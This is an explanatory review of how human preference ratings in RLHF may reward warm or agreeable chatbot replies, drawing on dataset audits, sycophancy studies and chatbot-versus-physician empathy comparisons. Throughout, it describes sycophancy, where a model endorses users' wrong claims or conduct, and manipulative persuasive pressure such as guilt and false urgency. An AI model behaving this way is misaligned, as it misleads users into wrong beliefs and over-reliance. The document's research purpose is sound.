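# Do human ratings reward warmth that raises trust in AI beyond its accuracy?

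## How ratings become rewards, and what warmth, trust and pressure mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. After this first training, a model tends to continue a text instead of answering it, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People tend to like replies that sound friendly and caring, so their judgements may steer training towards such replies. A caring reply may also make its reader more willing to take advice, good or bad. Researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine have each studied parts of this process, often using different words for the same thing.

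### From a choice to a score

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. Next, they collect people's preferences between replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

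The preferences come from raters, meaning anyone whose judgement of a reply is recorded, whether a paid annotator comparing replies or a user pressing thumbs-up. In an example from Lambert, a rater sees two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one calls the stress a normal reaction, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. The advice is nearly the same, and the rater picks one reply. A preference dataset consists of many such records, each containing a prompt, two or more replies and the rater's choice.

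The mark carries very little information. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had its early annotators rate each pair of replies on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the training used only which reply they preferred. The mark is the same whether a rater chose a reply for its accuracy or its kindness. The chosen reply may also be incorrect, because the rater only compares two replies and both may be wrong.

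To turn marks into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. It gives reply A a score rA and reply B a score rB, and the formula converts the gap between them into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

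Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, which depends only on the gap between them.

Training adjusts the reward model to fit the raters' choices. For each pair, a program uses the current scores to compute the probability of the choice the rater made. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.13 for a choice that was 88% likely and 2.13 for one that was 12% likely. The program then changes the reward model slightly to lower the penalty, with the least likely choices changing the scores most, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

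Because only the gap between two replies' scores counts, a reward model can learn a preference for warmth only from pairs whose replies differ in warmth or in something that goes with it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, makes the general point for a linear reward model, which scores a reply by a weighted sum of its features. Comparisons reveal a feature's weight only to the extent that the feature changes the gap. If the warm replies in a dataset are usually also the correct ones, raters' choices can't be used to tell whether they preferred warmth or correctness.

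### A toy example: a warm wrong answer outscores a plain right one

Suppose the raters' choices have produced a reward model of this form, with invented numbers:

reward = 1.0 × correctness + 0.5 × warmth

A correct, plain reply has correctness 1 and warmth 0, so it scores 1.0. A wrong but very warm reply has correctness 0 and warmth 2.5, so it scores 1.25. The gap is 0.25, so under the Bradley-Terry formula these raters pick the wrong reply with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25)), or about 56%, even though they value a unit of correctness twice as highly as a unit of warmth.

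The last step of RLHF can increase that lean. The language model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original. Without a limit like this, Lambert warns, the model may produce nonsense that scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) state in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if this step worked perfectly, each reply's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

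If the original model writes the two replies equally often, then with β at 1 the wrong, warm reply rises from 50% to 56% of the output, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. It reaches 73% with β at 4 and 92% with β at 10, so a slight preference in the data becomes a strong tendency in the model. Shapira and colleagues note that real training only approximates this ideal.

By the same arithmetic, the harm stays small on subjects the original model handles well. If it writes the wrong reply only 1% of the time, even a β of 10 raises that share to just 11%. If the model can also write a reply that is both correct and very warm, that reply scores 2.25 and makes up nearly all of the output. A reward for warmth therefore reduces accuracy mainly where the two are hard to combine, such as when the model lacks the right answer or the user does not want to hear it.

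Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour an agreeable reply because it feels more supportive or face-saving, even without sharing the user's belief. A rater may also hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as is normally the case when a user presses thumbs-up. Their argument concerns agreement with the user, not warmth, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreeable replies in three human datasets. Lambert warns that data which overweight supportiveness can reinforce flattery like that seen in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

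### Warmth, validation, endorsement and pressure

A rater might loosely call four things "supportive", but they can change a reply in different ways. Suppose a user writes that their new blood-pressure tablets make them dizzy and that they plan to stop taking them.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | Ring your doctor before you stop the tablets. A lower dose may end the dizziness. |
| Warmth | Thanks for telling me, and I hope you feel steadier soon. Do ring your doctor before you stop the tablets. A lower dose may end the dizziness. |
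| Emotional validation | Being dizzy day after day is unsettling, and anyone would be fed up with it. Ring your doctor before you stop the tablets. A lower dose may end the dizziness. |
| Endorsement | You are right to stop the tablets. They are doing you more harm than good. |
| Persuasive pressure | Ring your doctor today, before it is too late. Think what it would do to your children if you put this off. |

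Warmth is a friendly, caring style, separate from what the reply claims or advises. Emotional validation means telling users that their feelings are understandable. It is one form of expressed empathy, which covers any words that acknowledge the user's feelings and does not imply that the system feels anything. In the table, the warm and validating replies give the same advice as the plain one. Endorsement means telling users that their claim is true or their conduct is right. The endorsing reply reverses the advice, in a tone no warmer than the plain reply's. Persuasive pressure means pushing users towards a belief or an act with something other than reasons, such as flattery, guilt, urgency or claimed closeness. The pressuring reply uses fear and guilt to push the user to follow sound advice.

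Researchers define empathy and validation differently. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) counts a reply as empathic if it names the person's emotions, shows an understanding of them or gently asks about them, but excludes vague comfort such as "Everything will be okay." *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) defines validation as acknowledging, normalising or affirming feelings or experience, and lists "That makes sense" as an example. If someone is frustrated with their medication and plans to give it up, a reply of "That makes sense" could be approval of the frustration or of the plan. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of flattery in language models, includes respect for the person's "perspective or self-view" under emotional validation, which is even closer to agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use "validating"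 to mean agreeing. So a finding that people prefer "validating" replies may be about comfort in one paper and agreement in another.

Soothing users and endorsing their views can be measured separately, at least by trained judges. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. The judges, two other language models, scored the replies for nine behaviours, including emotional validation, agreement with the writer's account of events and agreement with the writer's moral judgement of others. Soothing behaviours, such as validation, were almost unrelated to endorsing behaviours, such as agreement, with a correlation of 0.04. Both personas made the replies more soothing than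 the default, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist, but the friend endorsed more than the default (up 0.21) and the therapist endorsed less (down 0.10).

Ordinary readers had trouble spotting endorsement. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to look for the same behaviours, and by majority vote they identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. The adults rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. The sample is small, and the trained annotators themselves agreed only moderately on endorsement (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.80 for soothing). Still, if raters miss endorsement when asked to look for it, simply having them choose between two replies is unlikely to screen it out.

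Endorsement can be the right response. If the user's doctor had already advised stopping the tablets, "You are right to stop" would be correct. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users when the case calls for correction or disagreement, so nobody can identify it without knowing something about the user's claim. When grading replies, Bhattacharjee and colleagues first judge whether the claim is valid, contested, refuted or impossible to check, and only then whether the reply should have challenged it. Users reasonably want politeness, empathy and rapport, but *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same wording can be good communication in one setting and uncritical reinforcement in another.

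Persuasive pressure differs from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and lets people weigh them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It looks for eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform and false urgency. The study treats such influence as a harm even when nothing bad comes of it, which would cover the pressured but sound advice in the table. Across its experiments, with 10,101 participants, the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

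Flattery can be either warmth or pressure. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which catalogues manipulative tactics, describes it as praise or validation used to lower resistance. "You clearly make careful decisions" is a kind remark at the end of a conversation, but just before a recommendation it can make the user less likely to resist the advice. A reward model that scores a reply by its wording could easily score both uses the same.

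### Trust, reliance and trust beyond accuracy

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the advice or accepting it, and researchers measure it by what people decide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, explains how the two can differ. People may place high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, or may have to depend on a system they distrust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about its source. The user with the tablets might show trust by rating the chatbot as highly dependable, and reliance by never ringing the doctor.

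A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, not whether they believed it or acted on it. Chat logs come a little closer to measuring belief and action. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user responses, but they caution that a log shows what users typed next and little about their beliefs or later decisions. Users asked for support or objected after 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. After the rest they carried on, which may mean that they believed the answer or that they had stopped caring.

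Whether more reliance is good depends on whether the advice is correct. Raees and Papangelis call it over-reliance when people accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. To rely on advice appropriately, people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

A second toy example shows how a warmer tone can raise reliance without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the tone raises the share of answers that users accept from 60% to 70%, whether the answers are right or wrong. If 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, users go from accepting 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones to accepting 56 and 14, an increase of 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. If only 50 of the 100 are right, users accept 5 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones.

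This is trust beyond accuracy, meaning that trust or reliance rises without a rise in correctness to justify it, so users also accept wrong advice more often. It need not leave them worse off. If 80 answers in 100 are right, users benefit overall from accepting more answers as long as accepting a wrong one does less than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That is plausible for recipes but doubtful for medication. The tone has not made users more discerning, since the share of accepted answers that are right is still 80%. An experiment that tests only correct advice, or reports only the average acceptance rate, cannot detect the problem.

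### Four links

For ratings to produce trust beyond accuracy, four things have to hold.

The first condition is that raters favour warmth itself, not the greater length or detail that may come with it. Second, the reward model must score warm replies higher, and the language model must become warmer as a result. This will not happen if the rated pairs of replies barely differ in tone or if developers correct for it. Third, users must act on the warmth, not just like a reply or call it trustworthy on a questionnaire. Fourth, accuracy must not rise as much as trust. If training makes a chatbot both warmer and more often right, some of the added trust is justified.

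Each link needs its own evidence, and if any link fails, the effect won't occur by this route. But chatbots can also become warmer without raters. Chi and colleagues made GPT-5.6 more soothing and more inclined to take the writer's side using only a two-sentence instruction to reply as a close friend.

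## What annotators reward: an audit of three preference datasets

If raters prefer warm replies, that preference should show in the datasets that reward models learn from. Most research on these datasets has measured how often raters choose the reply that agrees with the user, which is slightly different. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta published an audit of this kind covering three datasets, in which raters' choices were collected differently.

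For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is an open website where people type their own prompts and vote between two replies, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, which aims to capture diverse values, raters in five countries chose among four replies.

The team sampled up to 50,000 exchanges from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, where annotators chose among four replies, the team paired the chosen reply with each of the other three, which gave 32,891 comparisons.

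### Grading agreement and correctness separately

A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded every reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability. A reply scores 0 if it strongly challenges the user's claim, 1 if it challenges the claim softly, 2 if it asks a clarifying question and 3 if it is neutral. It scores 4 if it leaves out a concern it should have raised, 5 if it implies agreement and 6 if it agrees explicitly.

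A reply can be warm and still score 0. In one of the paper's worked examples, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the user's daughter has developed breathing problems. The user plans to wreck the landlord's ratings with reviews from multiple accounts. The expert-approved reply says that the situation is awful and the anger makes sense, but it counts as a strong challenge because it objects to the fake reviews and suggests one honest, documented review instead. The scale therefore measures something close to endorsement, and warmth affects the score only if it turns into agreement.

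The grader also labelled each claim by how well the evidence supports it. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is valid, and "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid. "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported, because the evidence neither supports nor refutes it. "Remote work is more productive" is contested, and "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. Two further labels cover partly valid claims and claims that rest on faith or values. These labels let the team distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement with the user.

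To check the grader, three of the authors judged whether each of 299 replies agreed inappropriately. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 (92%). In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged a reply that the majority had accepted. On another 99 replies, it matched the verdict of five experts 93% of the time.

These figures are for a yes-or-no verdict on a single reply. The main result depends on a finer judgement, which of two replies is more agreeable, and the grader is less reliable at this. When two other language models regraded pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two of the three graders gave the same answer (first reply, second reply or tie) on only 54% to 61% of pairs. Much of the disagreement was over what counts as a tie. The overall direction of the result was the same with all three graders.

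### A small lean, with many ties

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Margin | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

The margin is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. It would be about zero if raters paid no attention to agreement or anything correlated with it, and 100% if they chose the more agreeable reply every time and there were no ties.

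Ties pull the margin towards zero, so the margin depends on both how often the replies differ and how raters choose when they do. With ties excluded, the more agreeable reply wins about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. So when the replies differed, raters in the first two datasets preferred the more agreeable one about equally often, while those in the third showed almost no preference.

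Some of this lean is reasonable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the pairs in which only one of the two replies agreed inappropriately. In Chatbot Arena, the chosen reply did so in 10.9% of pairs and the rejected one in 8.8%, a gap of about 2 points. The gap was similar in HH-RLHF (2.3 points) and almost zero in Community Alignment (0.1). By the same count, chosen replies were less likely than rejected ones to make the opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right, in all three datasets. The gap was 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Raters penalized unwarranted challenges at least as consistently as they rewarded unwarranted agreement.

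### Where the lean is strongest

The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim. These are some of the margins:

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

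Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters often favour agreement most where it is appropriate, which weakens the claim that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. The HH-RLHF results fit this conclusion well. The Chatbot Arena results fit it less well, since their largest margin in the table, +23.4%, is for exchanges with an invalid claim and a moral or interpersonal subject. In such exchanges, a user might be wrong about how they treated someone and would rather not hear it.

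The contrast with Community Alignment's −2.3% is striking but less precise than it looks. The team reported any category with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, half of them ties, the margin is uncertain by about plus or minus 14 points, so a small negative value in a category of that size could easily be chance. The categories are also coarse, because an exchange contains two or more claims on average but takes the label of its worst one, and it can fall under several subjects. So in some "invalid, moral" exchanges, the false claim may be a factual one made in passing.

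The margin also varied with the user's attitude. The grader marked users as low in openness if they were defensive or plainly wanted validation, and high in openness if they invited criticism. When the claim was valid, Chatbot Arena's margin was +21.8% for users with low openness and +13.4% for those with high openness. When the claim was invalid and the user had high openness, the margin fell to −3.5%, so voters who invited criticism seem not to have penalized replies for telling them they were wrong.

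### Who was asked, and how

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters had different roles because the datasets were collected differently. A Chatbot Arena voter has usually typed the claim and may pick whichever reply they personally like. A Community Alignment rater, working on a project about diverse values, may judge the replies more deliberately. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture about people who judge replies to their own prompts.

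The effect of high stakes gives some support to this explanation. As the possible harm from wrong agreement went from low to high, the margin in Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8% to 16.3%, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. Real users may want reassurance when the answer matters to them, whereas crowdworkers playing the part of a user lose nothing by choosing the more cautious reply. This is only one reading, and the audit doesn't test it.

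Language doesn't explain why Community Alignment differs, because restricting it to English left a margin of +0.7%. But the datasets also differ in their topics. In Community Alignment, 37% of exchanges include a claim about the user's own character or abilities, against 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Even among American raters in Community Alignment, the margin ranged from +12.1% for partly valid factual claims to −14.2% for contested claims about the self. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to show the same pairs to similar raters and vary only what the raters are asked to judge.

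### The earlier case against human feedback

The view that raters reward sycophancy owes much to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. For each feature the first reply got +1, 0 or −1. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature shifted the rater's choice with the others held equal:

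P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + … + α23φ23)))

Here φ is the comparison on a feature and α is that feature's weight. The formula is Bradley-Terry with the gap in scores split into named parts. These 23 labels predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the regression had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters chose, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that differed from the alternative only in matching the user's beliefs would be chosen at most about 56% of the time.

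That is close to the 59% in the Meta audit, though the two teams used different methods and only Sharma and colleagues held other features equal. The teams disagree more about what this preference means than about its size. Sharma and colleagues asked which reply better matched the user's belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked whether the belief deserved agreement, and in HH-RLHF it often did.

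Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, from easy ones ("climate change is a hoax") to hard ones ("the sun is yellow when viewed from space"). Five crowdworkers compared a persuasive reply agreeing with each misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the people who supposedly held the mistaken beliefs, so their errors show that a well-written wrong answer can fool a rater, which is a different problem from raters enjoying flattery.

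### Tone itself

Evidence on warmth is thinner. The most direct comes from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *ELEPHANT*, which examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. GPT-4o marked whether each reply offered emotional validation, used indirect language such as "you might consider", limited its suggestions to coping, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. The preferred replies had significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing or limit their suggestions to coping.

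This is roughly the pattern to expect if raters like a gentle manner but don't ask for agreement on substance. But the comparison didn't control for length or quality, so the gentler replies may also have been longer or better written. Some of the preferences also came from AI rather than people, since 99 of the requests are from UltraFeedback, a dataset built on AI feedback. The published version of *ELEPHANT* covers four datasets and again finds more social sycophancy in the preferred replies, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

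A simpler measure of tone is almost unrelated to which replies annotators chose. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ran emotion and sentiment classifiers over HH-RLHF. Chosen replies expressed slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger. The correlation with being chosen was only about 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Length could hardly have hidden a larger effect, since chosen texts averaged only 16 characters longer.

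These figures may understate any taste for warmth. The texts averaged about 950 characters, much longer than the final replies that Oprea and Bâra print as samples, so the counts may include the earlier turns of each conversation. Those turns are the same in both versions and would dilute any difference.

The other reason is that cheerfulness is a poor proxy for empathy. "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" is warm, but a sentiment classifier could well score it as negative. A reply can also be cheerful without being empathetic. In one of the printed samples, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The rejected reply is "glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake", while the chosen one connects the drinking with stress and suggests deep breaths or mindfulness. A count of happy words would favour the rejected reply, although the chosen one shows more understanding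 of how the user feels.

The regression by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to isolating empathy from length. GPT-4 judged which reply better showed an understanding of the user's emotional state, and the regression included that judgment alongside friendliness, politeness and concision. Concision was defined as using fewer unnecessary words and staying on topic, so it controls for length only roughly. The ceiling of about 6 points for each feature applies to empathy too. But what people ordinarily call warmth covers several of the 23 features, including empathy, friendliness, politeness and perhaps optimism. A reply that shows more of all of them than the alternative could gain more than any single weight suggests, if raters like each one.

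### From labels to a trained model

The Meta team examined the choices in these datasets but did not train a model on them. A separate experiment in the paper did train a model, but on scores from automated judges. We can therefore only infer how a bias in the labels would change a chatbot.

A small preference in the ratings could become a larger one in the output. In the earlier toy example, with β at 4, a reply preferred 59% of the time over an otherwise equal one would make up 81% of the output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to score agreement highly in general. A model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would then reward agreement with false claims too. They recommend checking datasets by type of claim and reweighting them before training, but did not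 test whether this works.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In one stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies. In the next, the preference stage, it is trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Across the three models and three tests of sycophancy, the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

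Fine-tuning on examples raised the average score on the *ELEPHANT* measures, which include emotional validation, by 27 to 35 points over the original model. The preference stage then changed it by −2.4 points in SmolLM3, +4.0 in OLMo 3 and −0.8 in Tülu 3. Emotional validation rose sharply during fine-tuning in all three.

The preference data still leaned toward agreement with the user. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in each model that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly the training texts activated it. Chosen replies activated it more than rejected ones in all three model families. But the fine-tuning data activated it about as much on average, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The texts that activated the pattern most tended to be subjective and to contain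 words such as "pleased" and "glad", so it may also reflect a friendly tone.

Given these results, sycophancy is unlikely to come mainly from raters' choices during preference training, where developers usually look for its cause. Raters could still have had an earlier influence, because much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. A small model that imitates those models' replies could pick up the preferences of the people who rated them.

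## Chatbot and physician replies to patients: what raters call empathy

Preference datasets record which reply a rater chose but not how caring the rater found it. Medical researchers have asked about empathy directly, usually by showing people a physician's reply and a chatbot's reply to the same patient. In the best-known comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer physicians answer medical questions. In December 2022 they put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

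Three health professionals read each question with both replies, in random order and without the authors' names. They picked the better reply, then scored both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "empathy or bedside manner". They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Empathy scores averaged 3.65 for the chatbot and 2.15 for the physicians, and quality scores averaged 4.13 and 3.26.

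In one exchange, someone had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that would need urgent care and added that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy compared with 2.33 for the physician's. Only one sentence in the chatbot's reply expressed sympathy, and the two replies differed mostly in how much detail they gave.

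### Length, raters and volunteer physicians

The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. When they looked only at physician replies longer than the median, the chatbot's share of preferences fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it was 62.0%. Even then, the replies weren't matched for length, since the longest quarter of physician replies started at 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168.

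Other studies also suggest that raters find longer replies more empathic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 such comparisons, describes one in which medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies about plastic surgery as more empathic than clinicians' replies. The ratings for its brief replies did not differ significantly from the clinicians'. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) also reports that longer replies tended to get higher ratings for compassion.

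But raters can find chatbots' replies more empathic even when they are no longer than people's. In the first study of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, three language models and paid writers with a background in psychology answered Reddit posts by people seeking support. The human replies averaged 234 words and the models' between 147 and 234. Raters still gave the models 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy and the people 3.71, a standardised difference (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of about 0.4. Howcroft and colleagues put the difference in the Ayers study at 1.91. The chatbots' advantage was far smaller against people paid to write at length, but the settings differ too much to attribute the whole drop to length.

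Another limit is that the raters were coauthors of the study and judged messages meant for someone else. They also did not check accuracy separately, although it could influence their scores for quality. For a question about a head injury, they gave the physician's information a higher average score than the chatbot's (4.67 against 4.33), yet all three preferred the chatbot's reply. At least one of them must therefore have preferred the reply whose information they had scored lower. The chatbot's reply scored twice as high for empathy but was also much longer, so the reason for the choice is unclear.

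Finally, the physicians were answering strangers for free, with no medical records and no continuing responsibility for the patient. A two-line answer that would look curt from a family doctor may be generous under those conditions. Clinicians' messages to their own patients can also be restrained. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (2026) examined 483 replies to messages in which patients had given an opening for empathy. It classed 67.9% as acknowledging the patient's perspective and only 13% as also confirming it.

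### The same replies, read as a patient

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the Ayers questions with a different kind of rater, American adults who were asked to imagine being the patient. Each participant read one question and one reply, then rated the reply from 1 to 5. The study varied both who had written the reply and who participants believed had written it, so some people read a chatbot's reply labelled as a physician's, and others the reverse. To measure liking, the team asked participants how much they would like a doctor to respond to them in this way.

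| Actual author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust | Liking | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 | 3.86 | 4.19 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 | 3.45 | 3.94 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 | 2.79 | 3.22 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 | 2.60 | 3.10 |

Raters trusted the chatbot's text 0.82 points more than a physician's under either label, and they trusted replies 0.36 points more under a physician's name, whoever had written them. Ratings of empathy, liking and quality followed the same pattern. So the text mattered more than the name on it, and raters most trusted the replies that the chatbot wrote and the team attributed to a physician.

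The estimate of the label's effect is less reliable than the estimate of the text's effect. The team recruited 2,484 people but kept only the 1,454 who passed its checks, including one that asked them to recall the stated author. Of these, 978 thought a physician had written the replies and 476 thought a chatbot had. If the team assigned people evenly to the two labels, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot group.

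Eleven trained students, who did not know that any reply came from a chatbot, also coded the replies for 13 verbal elements. The chatbot's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings (a standardised difference of 0.79), more reassurance (0.44) and more praise for seeking help (0.66). The differences were larger for signs of attention and thoroughness: active listening (1.57), collaborative language (1.56), encouragement to follow up (1.44) and a clear structure (1.38). The largest difference (1.82) was that the physicians' replies seemed far more rushed.

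Ruben and colleagues grouped elements of the replies that tended to occur together, then tested which groups predicted higher empathy ratings. Two groups did so for the chatbot's replies. One combined validation, reassurance, listening, praise, attention to the patient's emotions and non-judgemental language. The other combined collaborative language with not seeming rushed. Medical detail and step-by-step guidance did not predict higher ratings for the chatbot. For the physicians' replies, higher ratings were predicted by a similar relational group and by a group that combined structure and follow-up. These groups explained 62% of the variation in the physicians' empathy ratings but only 22% of the variation in the chatbot's, perhaps because the chatbot's replies were more alike.

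This is some evidence that raters respond to warmth itself, but validation and careful listening fall into the same group, so the analysis can't separate their effects. Nobody added or removed a validating sentence while keeping the rest of a reply fixed. The analysis also predicted empathy, not trust. Because Ruben and colleagues did not assess whether the replies were correct, their results can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

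### Fifteen comparisons and a wide spread

In 13 of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the health professionals. The two exceptions concerned dermatology. The team pooled data from a slightly different set of 13 studies and found an average standardised difference of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour. This means that a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

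The results vary widely around the average, from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of GPT-4 over staff who handle patients' complaints. Some of the results less favourable to chatbots come from the studies closest to ordinary care. Clinicians answered their own patients and had access to those patients' records in only two of the 15 studies. One of these favoured GPT-4 by 0.48, and the other was the study that favoured dermatologists by 0.99.

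Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, often a single question such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" The other study used the CARE scale, a ten-item questionnaire about how well a clinician listens, understands and involves the patient. ChatGPT led by 1.38 points on this scale, which runs from 10 to 50. That is a standardised difference of 0.15, the smallest of the pooled results that favoured a chatbot. The larger differences all depend on raters' own idea of what empathy means, though one study isn't enough to show that better measurement shrinks the effect.

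The person who asked the question did not rate the answer in any of the studies. The raters were clinicians, students, members of the public or patients standing in for the one who asked, and they did not always agree. In a study of questions about lupus, patients rated ChatGPT's English replies 1.32 points higher than rheumatologists' replies on a ten-point scale, while rheumatologists who rated English replies saw almost no difference (0.13 points). For Chinese replies, the gap was larger among rheumatologists (0.48) than among patients (0.18).

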